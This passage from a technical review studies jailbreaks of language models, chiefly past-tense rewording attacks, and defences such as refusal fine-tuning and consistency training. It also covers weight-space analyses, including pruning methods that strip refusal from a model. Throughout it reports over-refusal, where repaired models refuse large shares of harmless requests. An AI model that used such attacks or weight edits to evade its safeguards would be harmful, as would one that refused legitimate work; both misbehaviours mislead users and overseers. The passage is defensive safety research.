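|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 25 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 47 | 25 |
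| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 74 | 51 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 65 | 61 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 56 | 94 |
| o1-mini | 3 | 84 | 50 | 45 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 50 | 56 |

The attack's success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% to 88% partly because it was allowed 20 attempts, but the first attempt alone succeeded 57% of the time. The judges' counts of harmful answers differ, partly because a question about the past encourages a historical answer, which may be of little use to an attacker. Even by the stricter Llama judge's count, the attack worked on most requests to GPT-4o.

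The future tense was less effective than the past tense on every model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two explanations. The training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, which would make the difference a matter of coverage. Or the models may have learned to treat questions about the future as more dangerous than questions about history. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the developers' training data is private.

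The attack succeeded almost every time on requests about hacking and fraud, but less often on those about harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Requests about the last three subjects tend to contain words that mark them as harmful in any tense, so the models may have been relying on those words.

The o1 models reason before they answer, and OpenAI had trained that reasoning on its usage policies. They still failed about as often as GPT-4o when GPT-4 was the judge, although their answers were often less specific. In summaries of their reasoning, the models typically acknowledged that the request might be harmful, then treated it as a historical question. This fits the coverage view no better than it fits the view that models recognise harm but fail to refuse.

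### Adding the missing examples

The best evidence for the coverage view is how easily Andriushchenko and Flammarion fixed the fault. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the 100 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They also mixed in ordinary conversations to limit over-refusal, which they measured on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

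| Share of refusal examples | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74 | 3 |
| 2 | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 22 |
| 10 | 2 | 32 |
| 30 | 0 | 61 |

Every mixture contained the same 394 refusals, and only the number of ordinary conversations changed, from about 19,300 in the 2% mixture to about 900 in the 30% mixture. Since the test requests were new, the model must have learned something about past-tense requests in general and not just memorised the 50 it had seen.

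The repaired model, however, may simply have learned to refuse every past-tense question on an alarming subject. Ruling this out would require asking it harmless questions about history, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion report no such test. The model refused 22% of harmless requests, which suggests that it had become more cautious in general.

The repair was less successful on other models. *ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) repeated it on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With 5% refusals in the mixture, the attack's success rate fell from 42% to 21% on Llama-3.1-8B but only from 51% to 47% on Qwen2.5-7B. The rate fell to zero on Gemma-2-9B, but that model's score on a general knowledge test dropped from 72.2% to 43.1%. With 30% refusals, no attack succeeded on Qwen, but it refused 98.5% of a set of difficult harmless prompts, up from 12.9%.

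Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, offer an explanation for why refusal training makes models refuse harmless requests. Harmful requests also contain harmless material, such as a polite opening or a mention of making a video, and the model learns to associate refusal with that material too. To test this, they rewrote harmful training requests to remove the harmful intent and keep everything else. A Llama-3 model without safety training refused 3.6% of these harmless versions. After refusal training with general harmless instructions mixed in, it refused 71.4%. It refused 45.4% when the rewritten requests kept less of the original material.

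Xue and colleagues then replaced the harmless part of the training data, about 22,000 general instructions, with 248 harmless examples built from such rewritten requests. Refusals of school maths problems fell from 95.8% to 1.0%. Attack success on the HEx-PHI benchmark was 2.1%, compared with zero for the general instructions, and the new model still refused 59.2% of a set of difficult harmless prompts. If coverage is the problem, the training set needs to include both each harmful phrasing and harmless requests that resemble it.

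### Rewording against newer models

Past-tense attacks had success rates of 28% to 51% on Park and colleagues' untreated models, all from 2024. Tests on the leading models of 2026 have used other kinds of rewording. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested an attack that added persuasive arguments to a harmful request, without feedback from the target model. The attack succeeded in 7.63% of attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, 3.00% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Claude Fable 5. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judges ruled the answer harmful.

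These are much lower than GPT-4o's 57% on the first past-tense attempt, though the attack and the judges differ. They are not comparable with the 88%, which allows 20 attempts per request. If every attempt had an independent 7.63% chance, 20 attempts would succeed on about 80% of requests:

1 − (1 − 0.0763)²⁰ ≈ 0.80

The figure would be about 8% at a rate of 0.42%. Both figures are probably too high, because real successes cluster on the easier requests, but they show that a model can have a considerable weakness even when the success rate per attempt is low.

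Simple framings can still jailbreak some recent models. In *ADVERSA* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave a harmful answer to the first message when it presented the request as academic research. The study ran only five conversations per model, which is too few to estimate how often such failures occur.

If the coverage view is right, models should improve as developers add the phrasings that attackers discover to the training data. But commercial systems also have filters outside the model, which can produce the same improvement. The o1 models already had an input filter in 2024, which blocked 78% of plain harmful requests and 27% of the past-tense ones.

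### Training a model to ignore the wrapper

A developer can use the model's own response to the plain request instead of writing a refusal for every new phrasing. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) do this in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They use matched pairs to train the model to treat the wrapped request P′ as it treats the plain request P, and they compare two versions of this training.

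The output-level version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from earlier work on biased answers. The original model π₀ answers the plain request, and training makes the same answer y likely after the wrapped one:

minimise −log π(y | P′), with y drawn from π₀(· | P)

The activation-level version, activation consistency training (ACT), uses no answers. Let h(P′) be the residual-stream activation of the model in training on the wrapped request, and h₀(P) that of the original model on the plain one. At each layer l and shared token t, training reduces the squared distance between them:

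minimise the average over l and t of ‖h(P′) − h₀(P)‖²

If the plain request gives (3, 1) and the wrapped one gives (1, 2), the squared differences add up to a loss of 4 + 1 = 5. The loss reaches zero when the wrapped request also gives (3, 1). The shared tokens are those after the last point where the two prompts differ, so if the wrapper adds text after the request, hardly any tokens are left to match.

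For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues wrapped requests from the HarmBench benchmark in several ways, including role-play, added prefixes and suffixes, and long lists of harmless requests. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. They trained four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2025.

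The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in per cent. The first two columns give attack success on two benchmarks. The last two give over-refusal on two kinds of harmless prompt, those that sound alarming and those written in the style of a jailbreak. "Older answers" means supervised training on responses from the previous Gemini model.

| Training | ClearHarm | WildguardTest | Over-refusal, alarming | Over-refusal, jailbreak style |
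|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 10.5 | 1.9 |
| Older answers | 11.2 | 13.9 | 17.4 | 12.5 |
| DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 16.3 | 36.2 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 18.6 | 4.8 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 22.1 | 26.9 |

BCT, DPO and training on older answers all made the model much more resistant to jailbreaks. All three train the model to give safe responses to wrapped requests, and this seems to matter more than whether the target response comes from the model itself. This supports the coverage view, but the tests mixed wrappers from training with new ones, so they can't show how far the improvement extends beyond the wrappers used in training.

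The last column shows that after BCT, the model refused 26.9% of harmless prompts in the style of a jailbreak, up from 1.9%, so it had partly learned to refuse the style. The choice of training pairs may explain this. Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused in plain form, so every target was a refusal. The BCT loss also allows training on harmless requests in the same wrapper, with the ordinary answers as targets, which would penalise a model for reacting to the wrapper alone. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding suitable harmless data would reduce over-refusal, but they did not test this. They also note that some other training settings gave smaller safety gains with less over-refusal.

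ACT's smaller effect is surprising if jailbreaks succeed because their activations differ from those of plain requests. An experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, suggests a reason. When Irpan and colleagues copied activations from the neutral prompt into the biased one at every layer and prompt position, Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. ACT reached only 64%. Matching the activations evidently reduces sycophancy, but training on the shared tokens only partly matched them.

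With BCT, a model can learn to answer two phrasings similarly without representing them similarly. In a sycophancy experiment on Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the answers to paired prompts more alike but moved their activations further apart. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, also found that BCT shifts activations in a different direction from ACT.

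Gautam and colleagues' jailbreak results are less encouraging. Irpan and colleagues had used BCT to cut attack success on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0% for Gemma 3 27B. When Gautam and colleagues used BCT for jailbreak training on the same model, the result was 51%, compared with 49% without the training. They report that jailbreak results varied between models, but both studies tested the same model here, and the cause of the difference is unclear.

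Gautam and colleagues also used BCT to teach the model to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejects its answers, and the attack success rate on ClearHarm rose to 87%. They suggest that the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request.

Consistency training also depends on the model behaving well on the plain prompt, because it teaches the model to copy that behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven methods to models deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods usually reduced some faults, such as exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, but they increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it. Irpan and colleagues avoided this problem by discarding any harmful request that the model already answered when asked plainly.

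### Training on the model's own answers

BCT generates its target answers once, before training starts, and then trains the model to imitate them. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this encourages the model to memorise surface patterns. In their version, the model answers the wrapped request itself at every step, and a frozen copy of the original model scores that answer as if it were a response to the plain request. Training minimises

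KL(π(· | P′) ‖ π₀(· | P))

which it estimates from the sampled answers by taking, at each token y_t,

log π(y_t | P′, earlier tokens) − log π₀(y_t | P, earlier tokens)

Suppose the model in training begins its answer to the wrapped request with "Sure" with probability 0.9 and "I" with probability 0.1, while the frozen copy, given the plain request, begins with them with probabilities 0.01 and 0.99. The difference in log probability is log(0.9/0.01), or about 4.5, for "Sure" and about −2.3 for "I". Training therefore lowers the probability of "Sure" and raises that of "I".

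Early in training, many sampled answers are harmful, so the model gets feedback on its own mistakes. This resembles the recovery training that Qi and colleagues proposed, but the feedback probably weakens after the first few tokens because the frozen copy is also vulnerable to prefilling.

Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests in role-play or scenario wrappers. Before training, attacks succeeded on 32% to 38% of 100 new requests in similar wrappers. Both methods cut this to between 0% and 4%. For a harder test, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model against each defended model. Each attacker had eight sessions of up to five attempts for each of 83 new requests. The table gives, as percentages, the attacker's success rate and the defended model's score on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

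| Model | Attacks, untrained | Attacks, BCT | Attacks, on-policy | GPQA, untrained | GPQA, BCT | GPQA, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95 | 16.9 | 0.0 | 40.9 | 39.4 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 12.0 | 1.2 | 57.1 | 16.7 | 37.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 62.6 | 3.5 | 57.6 |

The study's main text gives lower attack success rates against BCT, about 12% and 4% on the two Qwen models. The zero success rate on gpt-oss-20b is weak evidence that BCT works, because the model's GPQA score of 3.5% is far below random guessing, and a model that damaged could hardly give a useful answer to a harmful request. On-policy training preserved much more ability, although Qwen3-8B lost 19 points, which is too much to call "minimal".

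This result is encouraging for the coverage view, but only within one attack family. A hundred training examples protected the models against new requests and against an attacker that adapted its wording to the models. But the attacker also learned from role-play and scenario examples, so its attacks may have stayed close to the training set. Han and colleagues don't report how often the models refused harmless requests in the same wrappers, so the models may again have learned to refuse the format.

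### What counts as a new phrasing

A past-tense question shares most of its words with the original request, while a French translation shares almost none. If coverage were a matter of surface form, safety training in English should extend to the past tense more readily than to French. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point to earlier studies that found the opposite, with preference training in English also reducing harmful output in other languages. (This transfer is incomplete, since translation can still work as a jailbreak.)

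They suggest that a model maps the same idea in different languages to similar activations, but must represent tenses differently. If so, the training data covers any phrasing whose activations resemble those of the training examples, whatever its words. The idea needs some refinement, because a model must also represent which language a prompt is in, or it couldn't reply in that language. Coverage should depend on whether the new phrasing changes the activations along the directions that trigger refusal.

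In the earlier rank-one example, the model refuses when 5 times the request's component along v exceeds 2. Suppose the French version of a request has a component of 0.8 and the past-tense version has a component of 0.2. The model refuses the French version, which gives 4, but complies with the past-tense version, which gives 1. The coverage view and Jain and colleagues' account both describe this same failure, the first in terms of the training data and the second in terms of the weights. The coverage view also claims that more data will fix it.

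Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not measure activations, but Park and colleagues provide some evidence that information about tense affects refusal. In each of their four models, they found attention heads involved in successful past-tense jailbreaks but not in failed ones. Switching these heads off cut attack success by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 or 2 for random heads. In Llama, a simple classifier could tell past from present tense about 77% of the time from the output of the best head. Most of the attacks still worked with the heads switched off, so the heads are only part of the explanation.

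Xue and colleagues found a similar relationship for over-refusal. In a Llama-2 model, activations on harmless prompts were closer to those on the rewritten training requests when the model refused than when it answered. Refusal thus seems to extend to prompts with similar activations, whether they are harmful or harmless.

Safety training might also fail on past-tense requests because it has to work against what the model learned from ordinary instruction data. That data presumably contains many questions about historical wars, crimes and poisons, with full answers. Translating a request into French creates no such conflict. The conflict would help explain why the past-tense repair increased over-refusal, but nobody has tested this explanation by varying the number of history questions in the training data.

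### One repair at a time

A model can resist one kind of phrasing and still fail on another. As scored by the Llama judge, optimised suffixes built on an older model succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of the time against GPT-4o, whereas rewording requests in the past tense worked on 65% of requests to GPT-4o. Past-tense requests also worked on R2D2, which had been trained against optimised suffixes. Fixing one weakness therefore doesn't show that a model will resist the next phrasing, and separate tests are needed to determine whether training on several attack families protects against a new one.

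Some attacks contain no harmful phrasing that could be added to the training data. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests requests whose harmful aim is scattered in fragments through a long text, so the model has to infer it. Two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model refused every time the text stated the aim outright, but less reliably when they had to infer it. They also refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% for the original model. A training set could include examples of such inference, but the model would have to learn from them to act on a conclusion it has reached itself.

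## Is the safety change small and separable in the weights?

In their small models, Jain and colleagues found that ΔW, the weight change from safety fine-tuning, acts mainly along a few input directions. If safety training also changes only a small part of a real model, and nothing else depends on that part, developers could locate it and protect it from later training, but anyone with access to the weights could also remove it.

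The safety change might be small, meaning that a few weights or directions account for it. It might also be separable, meaning that those weights or directions do little except produce refusals. Either can be true without the other. A small change can also generalise broadly. The update in the rank-one example has a single input direction, but it would generalise perfectly if every harmful request had a large component along that direction, however the user phrased it, and harmless requests had none.

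### Cutting refusal out of a model

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights that refusal depends on in two Llama-2 chat models. (This is a different group from the one that wrote *Jailbroken*.) They scored every weight twice, once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary instructions paired with normal answers. For a weight w and a loss L, their main score is

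|w · ∂L/∂w|, averaged over the examples

This approximates how much the loss would change if w were zero. A weight of 0.5 with a derivative of 0.2 scores 0.1.

Many weights that a model uses to refuse requests also matter for everything else, because the model has to understand a request before it can refuse it. Wei and colleagues therefore selected the weights with the highest safety scores, excluding any that also scored high on ordinary instructions. The selected weights made up less than 3% of the total, and setting them to zero raised attack success to nearly 100%.

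They also did this with directions. Let the columns of X be the activations that reach a matrix W while the model writes refusals. The singular value decomposition of WX gives the output directions that W uses most for refusals. The same calculation on ordinary answers gives the directions it uses most for those. If Π_s and Π_u are the projections onto these two sets of directions, the part to remove is

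(I − Π_u) Π_s W

Suppose the top direction for refusals is (0.6, 0.8) and the top direction for ordinary answers is (1, 0). The formula drops the first coordinate of the refusal direction, which ordinary answers also use, and removes only W's output along the remaining part, (0, 0.8).

In one test, they removed six directions per matrix, out of 4,096, and protected the 96 most important for ordinary answers. The attack success rate on plain harmful requests rose from zero to 71%. It reached 97% with optimised suffixes and 91% with altered sampling settings. Average accuracy on six standard tests stayed at 58%. (The paper's summary figure of 2.5% is an upper limit, because it covers removals of up to 100 directions.)

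The 3% result is weaker evidence than the test with six directions, in which accuracy did not fall at all. Wei and colleagues report that accuracy stayed above 50%, but random guessing would score about 37.5% on this mix of two-way and four-way questions. A model that drops from 58% to 50% has lost more than a third of its margin over chance. They also counted any answer without the usual refusal phrases as a successful attack, so a garbled answer would count.

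Wei and colleagues could separate safety from general ability only after subtracting what refusals and ordinary answers share. When they skipped that step and removed just the most important safety direction from each matrix, accuracy fell to 38%, which is about chance. The directions that matter most for refusal are therefore also essential for ordinary answers. Removing only what is left after the subtraction is still enough to stop the model refusing.

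They also used classifiers to look for the safety-critical parts. Classifiers on more than half of the attention heads separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy, but removing the best of these heads disabled refusal less selectively than removing the isolated weights did. Kwon's harm direction similarly detected harmful requests very well but controlled refusal poorly.

Freezing the weights with the highest safety scores mostly failed to protect refusal from later training, although it should work if refusal depends on a small set of weights. Wei and colleagues froze these weights in the 7-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions, which is known to weaken refusals. With ten training examples, freezing 67% of all weights reduced the attack success rate from 53% to 23%. With 100 examples, freezing the same share reduced it only from 94%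 to 89%.

They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old safety mechanism. A simpler possibility is that the frozen weights still work but receive different inputs, because the unfrozen weights in earlier layers have changed. Either way, freezing the weights that are necessary for refusal can fail to preserve it.

### Restoring refusal with a few directions

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, worked with the weight update itself. They safety-trained Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B with DPO, on a dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless answers, and computed the singular value decomposition of each matrix's update. They then added only part of the update back to the base model:

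W_base + P_k ΔW, with P_k = U_k U_kᵀ

where the columns of U_k are the top k output directions of ΔW. For most of the models, three directions per matrix were enough to bring the attack success rate on 100 plain harmful requests down to zero. The Llama model with the most safety data needed six.

These few directions make up a small part of the update. For the Llama models, the top ten have 39% to 47% of the update's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Squaring those shares gives their share of the sum itself, which this literature calls the energy, as roughly 15% to 22%. Most of the update is therefore unnecessary for refusing plain requests.

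This doesn't show that the top directions are specific to safety. Perin and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if the judge gave it the worst score on a five-point scale, so vague or broken answers counted as safe. They also tested these reduced models only on harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would also have scored as safe.

Their main purpose was to protect the model from later fine-tuning by strengthening the top directions:

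W_base + ΔW + α P_k ΔW

Strengthening the directions, with k = 6 and α = 1.25, lowered the attack success rate after fine-tuning on harmless instructions from 52% to 7%, and after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples from 63% to 9%. The protection was less reliable against ten examples that trained the model to be absolutely obedient. Three runs gave 12%, 38% and 77%, and a Llama model with less safety data became more vulnerable (81% rather than 69%). Strengthening the directions also lowered the model's helpfulness score from 2.08 to 1.79 out of 5 before any further fine-tuning, and shortened some of its refusals to "No".

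Perin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning weakens safety by counteracting the top directions, because these directions make up a smaller share of the total update afterwards. For the Llama model with the most safety data, the top ten directions' share of the update's norm fell from 39% to 22% after fine-tuning on maths problems.

But that share can fall even if the safety part stays intact. Suppose the update has length 3 along the top directions and 4 elsewhere, for a total length of 5 and a share of 60%. If fine-tuning adds a change of length 12 at right angles to both, the total length becomes 13 and the share drops to 23%, although the part along the top directions is still 3.

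Their tests used only plain requests, so it is also unknown whether the top three or six directions would make the model refuse a request inside a jailbreak prompt.

### Curvature is a different quantity

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimated rank of 8 for safety and 11 for utility. These numbers aren't directly comparable to the three to six directions above because they describe a different quantity.

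Guo and colleagues measured how strongly the probability of a given answer responds to small changes in the weights. They used 100 harmful requests, with refusals as the answers, and 100 science questions with their correct answers. For each example, let g be the gradient of the answer's log probability with respect to the weights in one matrix. They then averaged over the N examples:

F = (1/N) Σ g gᵀ

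This is the empirical Fisher matrix. Each of its eigenvectors is a combination of weights, and the corresponding eigenvalue is the average squared response to a small change along that combination. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals, compared with 27% for the science questions. The ranks of 8 and 11 are the numbers of eigenvalues above a cutoff.

Neither number is the rank of ΔW, because Guo and colleagues report them alongside measurements of the model before safety training, when there was no update to measure. The ranks also depend on the method. An average over 100 gradients can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, however many weights the matrix has. Refusals resemble one another much more than answers to science questions do, which would make their gradients more alike. If all 100 gradients were identical, the rank would be 1. Repeating the measurement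 with harmless prompts that all have the same reply would show how much of the difference between 8 and 11 comes from similarity between the replies.

The same caution applies to the changes in curvature. Safety training reduced the largest safety eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers. Some reduction is expected because the trained model was almost certain to refuse, and the gradient of log p is small when p is close to 1. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the safety eigenvalue for one MLP matrix in the last layer rose by a factor of 11.2, while the corresponding eigenvalue for science questions rose by a factor of 1.2. The safety eigenvalue would rise like this in any model that became less certain to refuse, whatever the cause.

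After fine-tuning on those 100 examples, Guo and colleagues could still detect a refusal signal that grew through the middle and late layers, but a compliance signal now outweighed it. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the attack success rate without changing the weights. Much of the refusal mechanism can therefore survive in a model that no longer refuses, which helps explain why freezing failed.

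### Looking for a subspace that belongs to safety alone

Several defences assume that the main directions of a safety update are specific to safety. If they are, a developer could fine-tune a model on new data and then filter out any change along those directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters. (Guo and colleagues cite this study among those showing that safety occupies a low-dimensional subspace, although its conclusion is close to the opposite.)

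For each model, Ponkshe and colleagues computed the alignment update by subtracting the base model's weights from the released chat model's weights. For some models, they also trained the base model only on safe answers, to get an update closer to pure safety training. They then fine-tuned the aligned or safety-trained models on useful data (maths problems), on harmful answers, or on a mixture of the two.

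Their first experiment asked whether harmful training uses the main alignment directions more than useful training does. With P_k defined as before, but from the alignment or safety update, they measured what fraction of a new update Δ lies in the top k directions:

E_k = ‖P_k Δ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

The ratio is the share of an update's energy that lies in the chosen directions, so an update with an energy of 9 in those directions and 16 elsewhere has a ratio of 9/25, or 0.36. For both kinds of training, the ratio rose in proportion to the number of directions, k, and was no higher for the top directions than for random ones, so neither update was concentrated in the top directions.

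They then kept only the part P_k Δ of the new update and tested the model. For the aligned models, the table shows the results of keeping either the top half or a random half of the alignment update's own directions. The maths columns give the percentage of problems solved, and the harm columns give an average score from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Model | Maths, before | Maths, full update | Maths, top half | Maths, random half | Harm, before | Harm, full update | Harm, top half | Harm, random half |
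|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13 | 36 | 25 | 23 | 2.80 | 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.37 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47 | 61 | 55 | 53 | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61 | 72 | 65 | 64 | 1.47 | 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.62 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74 | 81 | 76 | 74 | 1.30 | 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| Llama-2 7B | 20 | 30 | 26 | 25 | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09 |

Both kinds of training had more effect through the top half than through a random half. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along the top directions has a large effect on the model's behaviour, and that these directions amplify useful and harmful learning equally.

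The word "equally" is too strong for these numbers. On Llama-2 7B, the top half produced 52% of the full rise in harmfulness, and the random half produced 21%. For maths, they produced 60% and 50% of the full gain. The top half's advantage over the random half was larger for harmful training than for maths in four of the five models, although only slightly in Llama-3.2 1B. This is weak evidence because the maths gains are small and rounded, but the top directions could still be partly specific to safety.

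The second experiment used a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples. This time Ponkshe and colleagues removed the part of the update along the top directions, which should reduce harmfulness more than maths ability if those directions are specific to safety. They report that both fell together, and that maths fell faster than when they removed random directions. This result comes from their plots. The accompanying table seems to give scores for keeping the directions instead, since both scores rise with the number of directions.

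In the third experiment, they compared the updates with one another. For each of two updates, they took the smallest number of top output directions that reaches a chosen share of its energy. If the columns of Q_A and Q_B are these directions, k_A and k_B in number, the overlap is

‖Q_Aᵀ Q_B‖² / min(k_A, k_B)

The overlap is 1 if the smaller set lies within the span of the larger and 0 if the two are perpendicular. Two random sets of k_A and k_B directions in d dimensions have an expected overlap of max(k_A, k_B)/d. For example, two planes in ten dimensions that share one axis and are otherwise perpendicular overlap by 0.5, while random planes overlap by 0.2 on average.

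All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, and the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should overlap most, because one adds refusals and the other removes them. In the models trained only on safe answers, the safety update overlapped more with the maths update than with the harmful one.

The comparison with the alignment update is not quite fair. The useful and harmful updates start from the same model and use the same training settings, while the alignment update comes from the developer's much longer training. The shared settings alone might make the useful and harmful updates more alike.

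The models trained only on safe answers avoid part of this problem, but they were not very safe. The safety-trained Llama-2 7B had a harm score of 3.54, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for the released chat model. Its update taught so little refusal that it is poorly suited to finding a refusal subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues also repeated their weight experiments on a 1-billion-parameter model that they safety-trained with DPO, and found the same pattern.

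The fourth experiment used the overlap measure to compare activations on maths problems and on two sets of harmful prompts. Activations on the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with those on the maths problems. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that harmful prompts do not occupy a distinct linear region of activation space.

This measure can miss a clear separation. Suppose all harmless prompts have the activation (10, 1) and all harmful ones have (10, −1). The top directions of the two groups are nearly parallel, with an overlap of 0.96, but the second coordinate separates the groups perfectly (AUROC of 1). The overlap depends mostly on the directions in which activations are largest, while a harmfulness or refusal direction may account for only a small part of an activation's size.

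The experiment is therefore consistent with the findings of Arditi and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, who found directions that change a model's refusals or its judgement of harm. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions exist in a given model. They dispute the stronger claim that safety has its own stable subspace, which a developer can edit without affecting anything else.

### How many directions does an update use?

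Researchers have described fine-tuning updates both as nearly full-rank and as concentrated in a few directions. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) shows that both can be true of the same matrix.

Let s_i be the singular values of an update, p_i the share of the update's energy in direction i, and q_i the value of s_i divided by the sum of the singular values. The table gives five measures for Qwen2.5 0.5B after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, each as a percentage of the highest possible rank. The noise baseline is the difference between two random initialisations of the model.

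| Measure | Definition | Update | Noise | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of s_i at or above 1% of s₁ | 97.3 | 99.6 | 97.6 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ q_i log q_i) | 81.6 | 92.8 | 84.6 |
| 90% energy rank | directions needed for 90% of the energy | 54.1 | 71.6 | 59.0 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ p_i² | 38.1 | 75.4 | 53.7 |
| Stable rank | 1 / p₁ | 9.7 | 43.6 | 17.8 |

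The update is at 97% of full rank by the threshold count, which is close to noise, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The measures differ because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1 has a threshold count of 100, since every value is above 0.1. Its stable rank is only 1.99, which is its total energy (100 + 99 = 199) divided by the energy of its top direction (100).

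The noise baseline also helps interpret the results of Perin and colleagues. The stable rank of a random square matrix is about a quarter of its full rank, so in a 4,096 × 4,096 random matrix, the top direction would have about 0.1% of the energy and the top ten at most 1%. The top ten directions of their safety updates had roughly 15% to 22%, so these updates are much more concentrated than noise.

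A concentrated update isn't necessarily a sign of safety training, however. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5 0.5B on instructions, Wikipedia articles or Python code, using the same number of training tokens for each, and got stable ranks of 9.7%, 9.3% and 9.4%. Wikipedia text with its words shuffled gave the most concentrated update, at 4.2%, and the reason is unclear. In a second small model, the type of data made more difference, but instruction tuning again did not stand out.

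Preference training gave a similar result. Altaf trained the model with DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers, then repeated the training with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of the pairs. The first model chose the preferred answer in 65% of new pairs and the second in 51%, which is about chance. But the two weight updates had almost the same stable rank, 5.3% and 5.5%.

The DPO loss probably explains this. At the start of training, swapping the two answers in a pair reverses the gradient for that pair, so the control run sums much the same gradients with about half of the signs flipped. Rank measures don't depend on the sign of an update, since ΔW and −ΔW have the same singular values. Flipping the signs for only some pairs could still change the spectrum, but it made little difference here.

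An overlap measure like the one Ponkshe and colleagues used also failed to separate the real run from the swapped control. For the top 16 directions, the real update overlapped with the control by 0.27 and with a second real run by 0.28. The cosine between whole updates, which accounts for sign, was 0.084 between the two real runs and 0.040 between the first real run and the control. It was 0.001 between the second real run and the control, but those two shared fewer training pairs. Updates that teach different things can therefore overlap in their top directions about as much as updates that teach the same thing. The strong overlap between useful and harmful training may largely reflect directions that any fine-tuning uses.

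None of these training sets isolated refusals. The instructions and preference pairs were general, and the released chat models that Altaf also measured combine safety training with other training. The study therefore shows that concentrated updates are normal in fine-tuning, but leaves open what an update from refusal training alone looks like. Finding out would require a model trained on refusals and a matched control trained on equally repetitive but harmless replies.

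Rank measures are also a poor guide to how much an update changes a model. Wu and colleagues had earlier found that post-training barely changes the effective rank of the weights themselves, and took this as evidence that post-training is superficial. Altaf added a random update the same size as the real one to Qwen3 0.6B. The effective rank changed by only 0.5%, but the share of maths problems solved fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%.

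The change is also harder to measure in released models because their published weights are usually rounded. In one preference-training stage of the open OLMo 2 1B model, 39% of the entries in the update were exactly zero, and only 13% of its directions were stronger than rounding error alone could produce. Researchers can also subtract the wrong checkpoint. The obvious base model for OLMo 2's instruction-tuned version was unrelated to it, but the difference between the two still looked like a normal update. Altaf recommends checking the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights, which was close to zero for this pair and at least 0.99 for the correct pair.

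### How new are the new output directions?

The output directions of ΔW lie largely outside the old matrix's column space. Jain and colleagues compared this result with a control model but not with chance. The calculation below, which is not part of their analysis, gives the chance level.

The first MLP matrix in their models maps 192 numbers to 768, so the old matrix can produce outputs in at most 192 of the 768 dimensions. On average, a random direction of length 1 has 1/768 of its squared length in each dimension, so at most

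192/768 = 0.25

of its squared length lies inside the old column space. At least 0.75 lies outside, which corresponds to a sine of about

√0.75 ≈ 0.87

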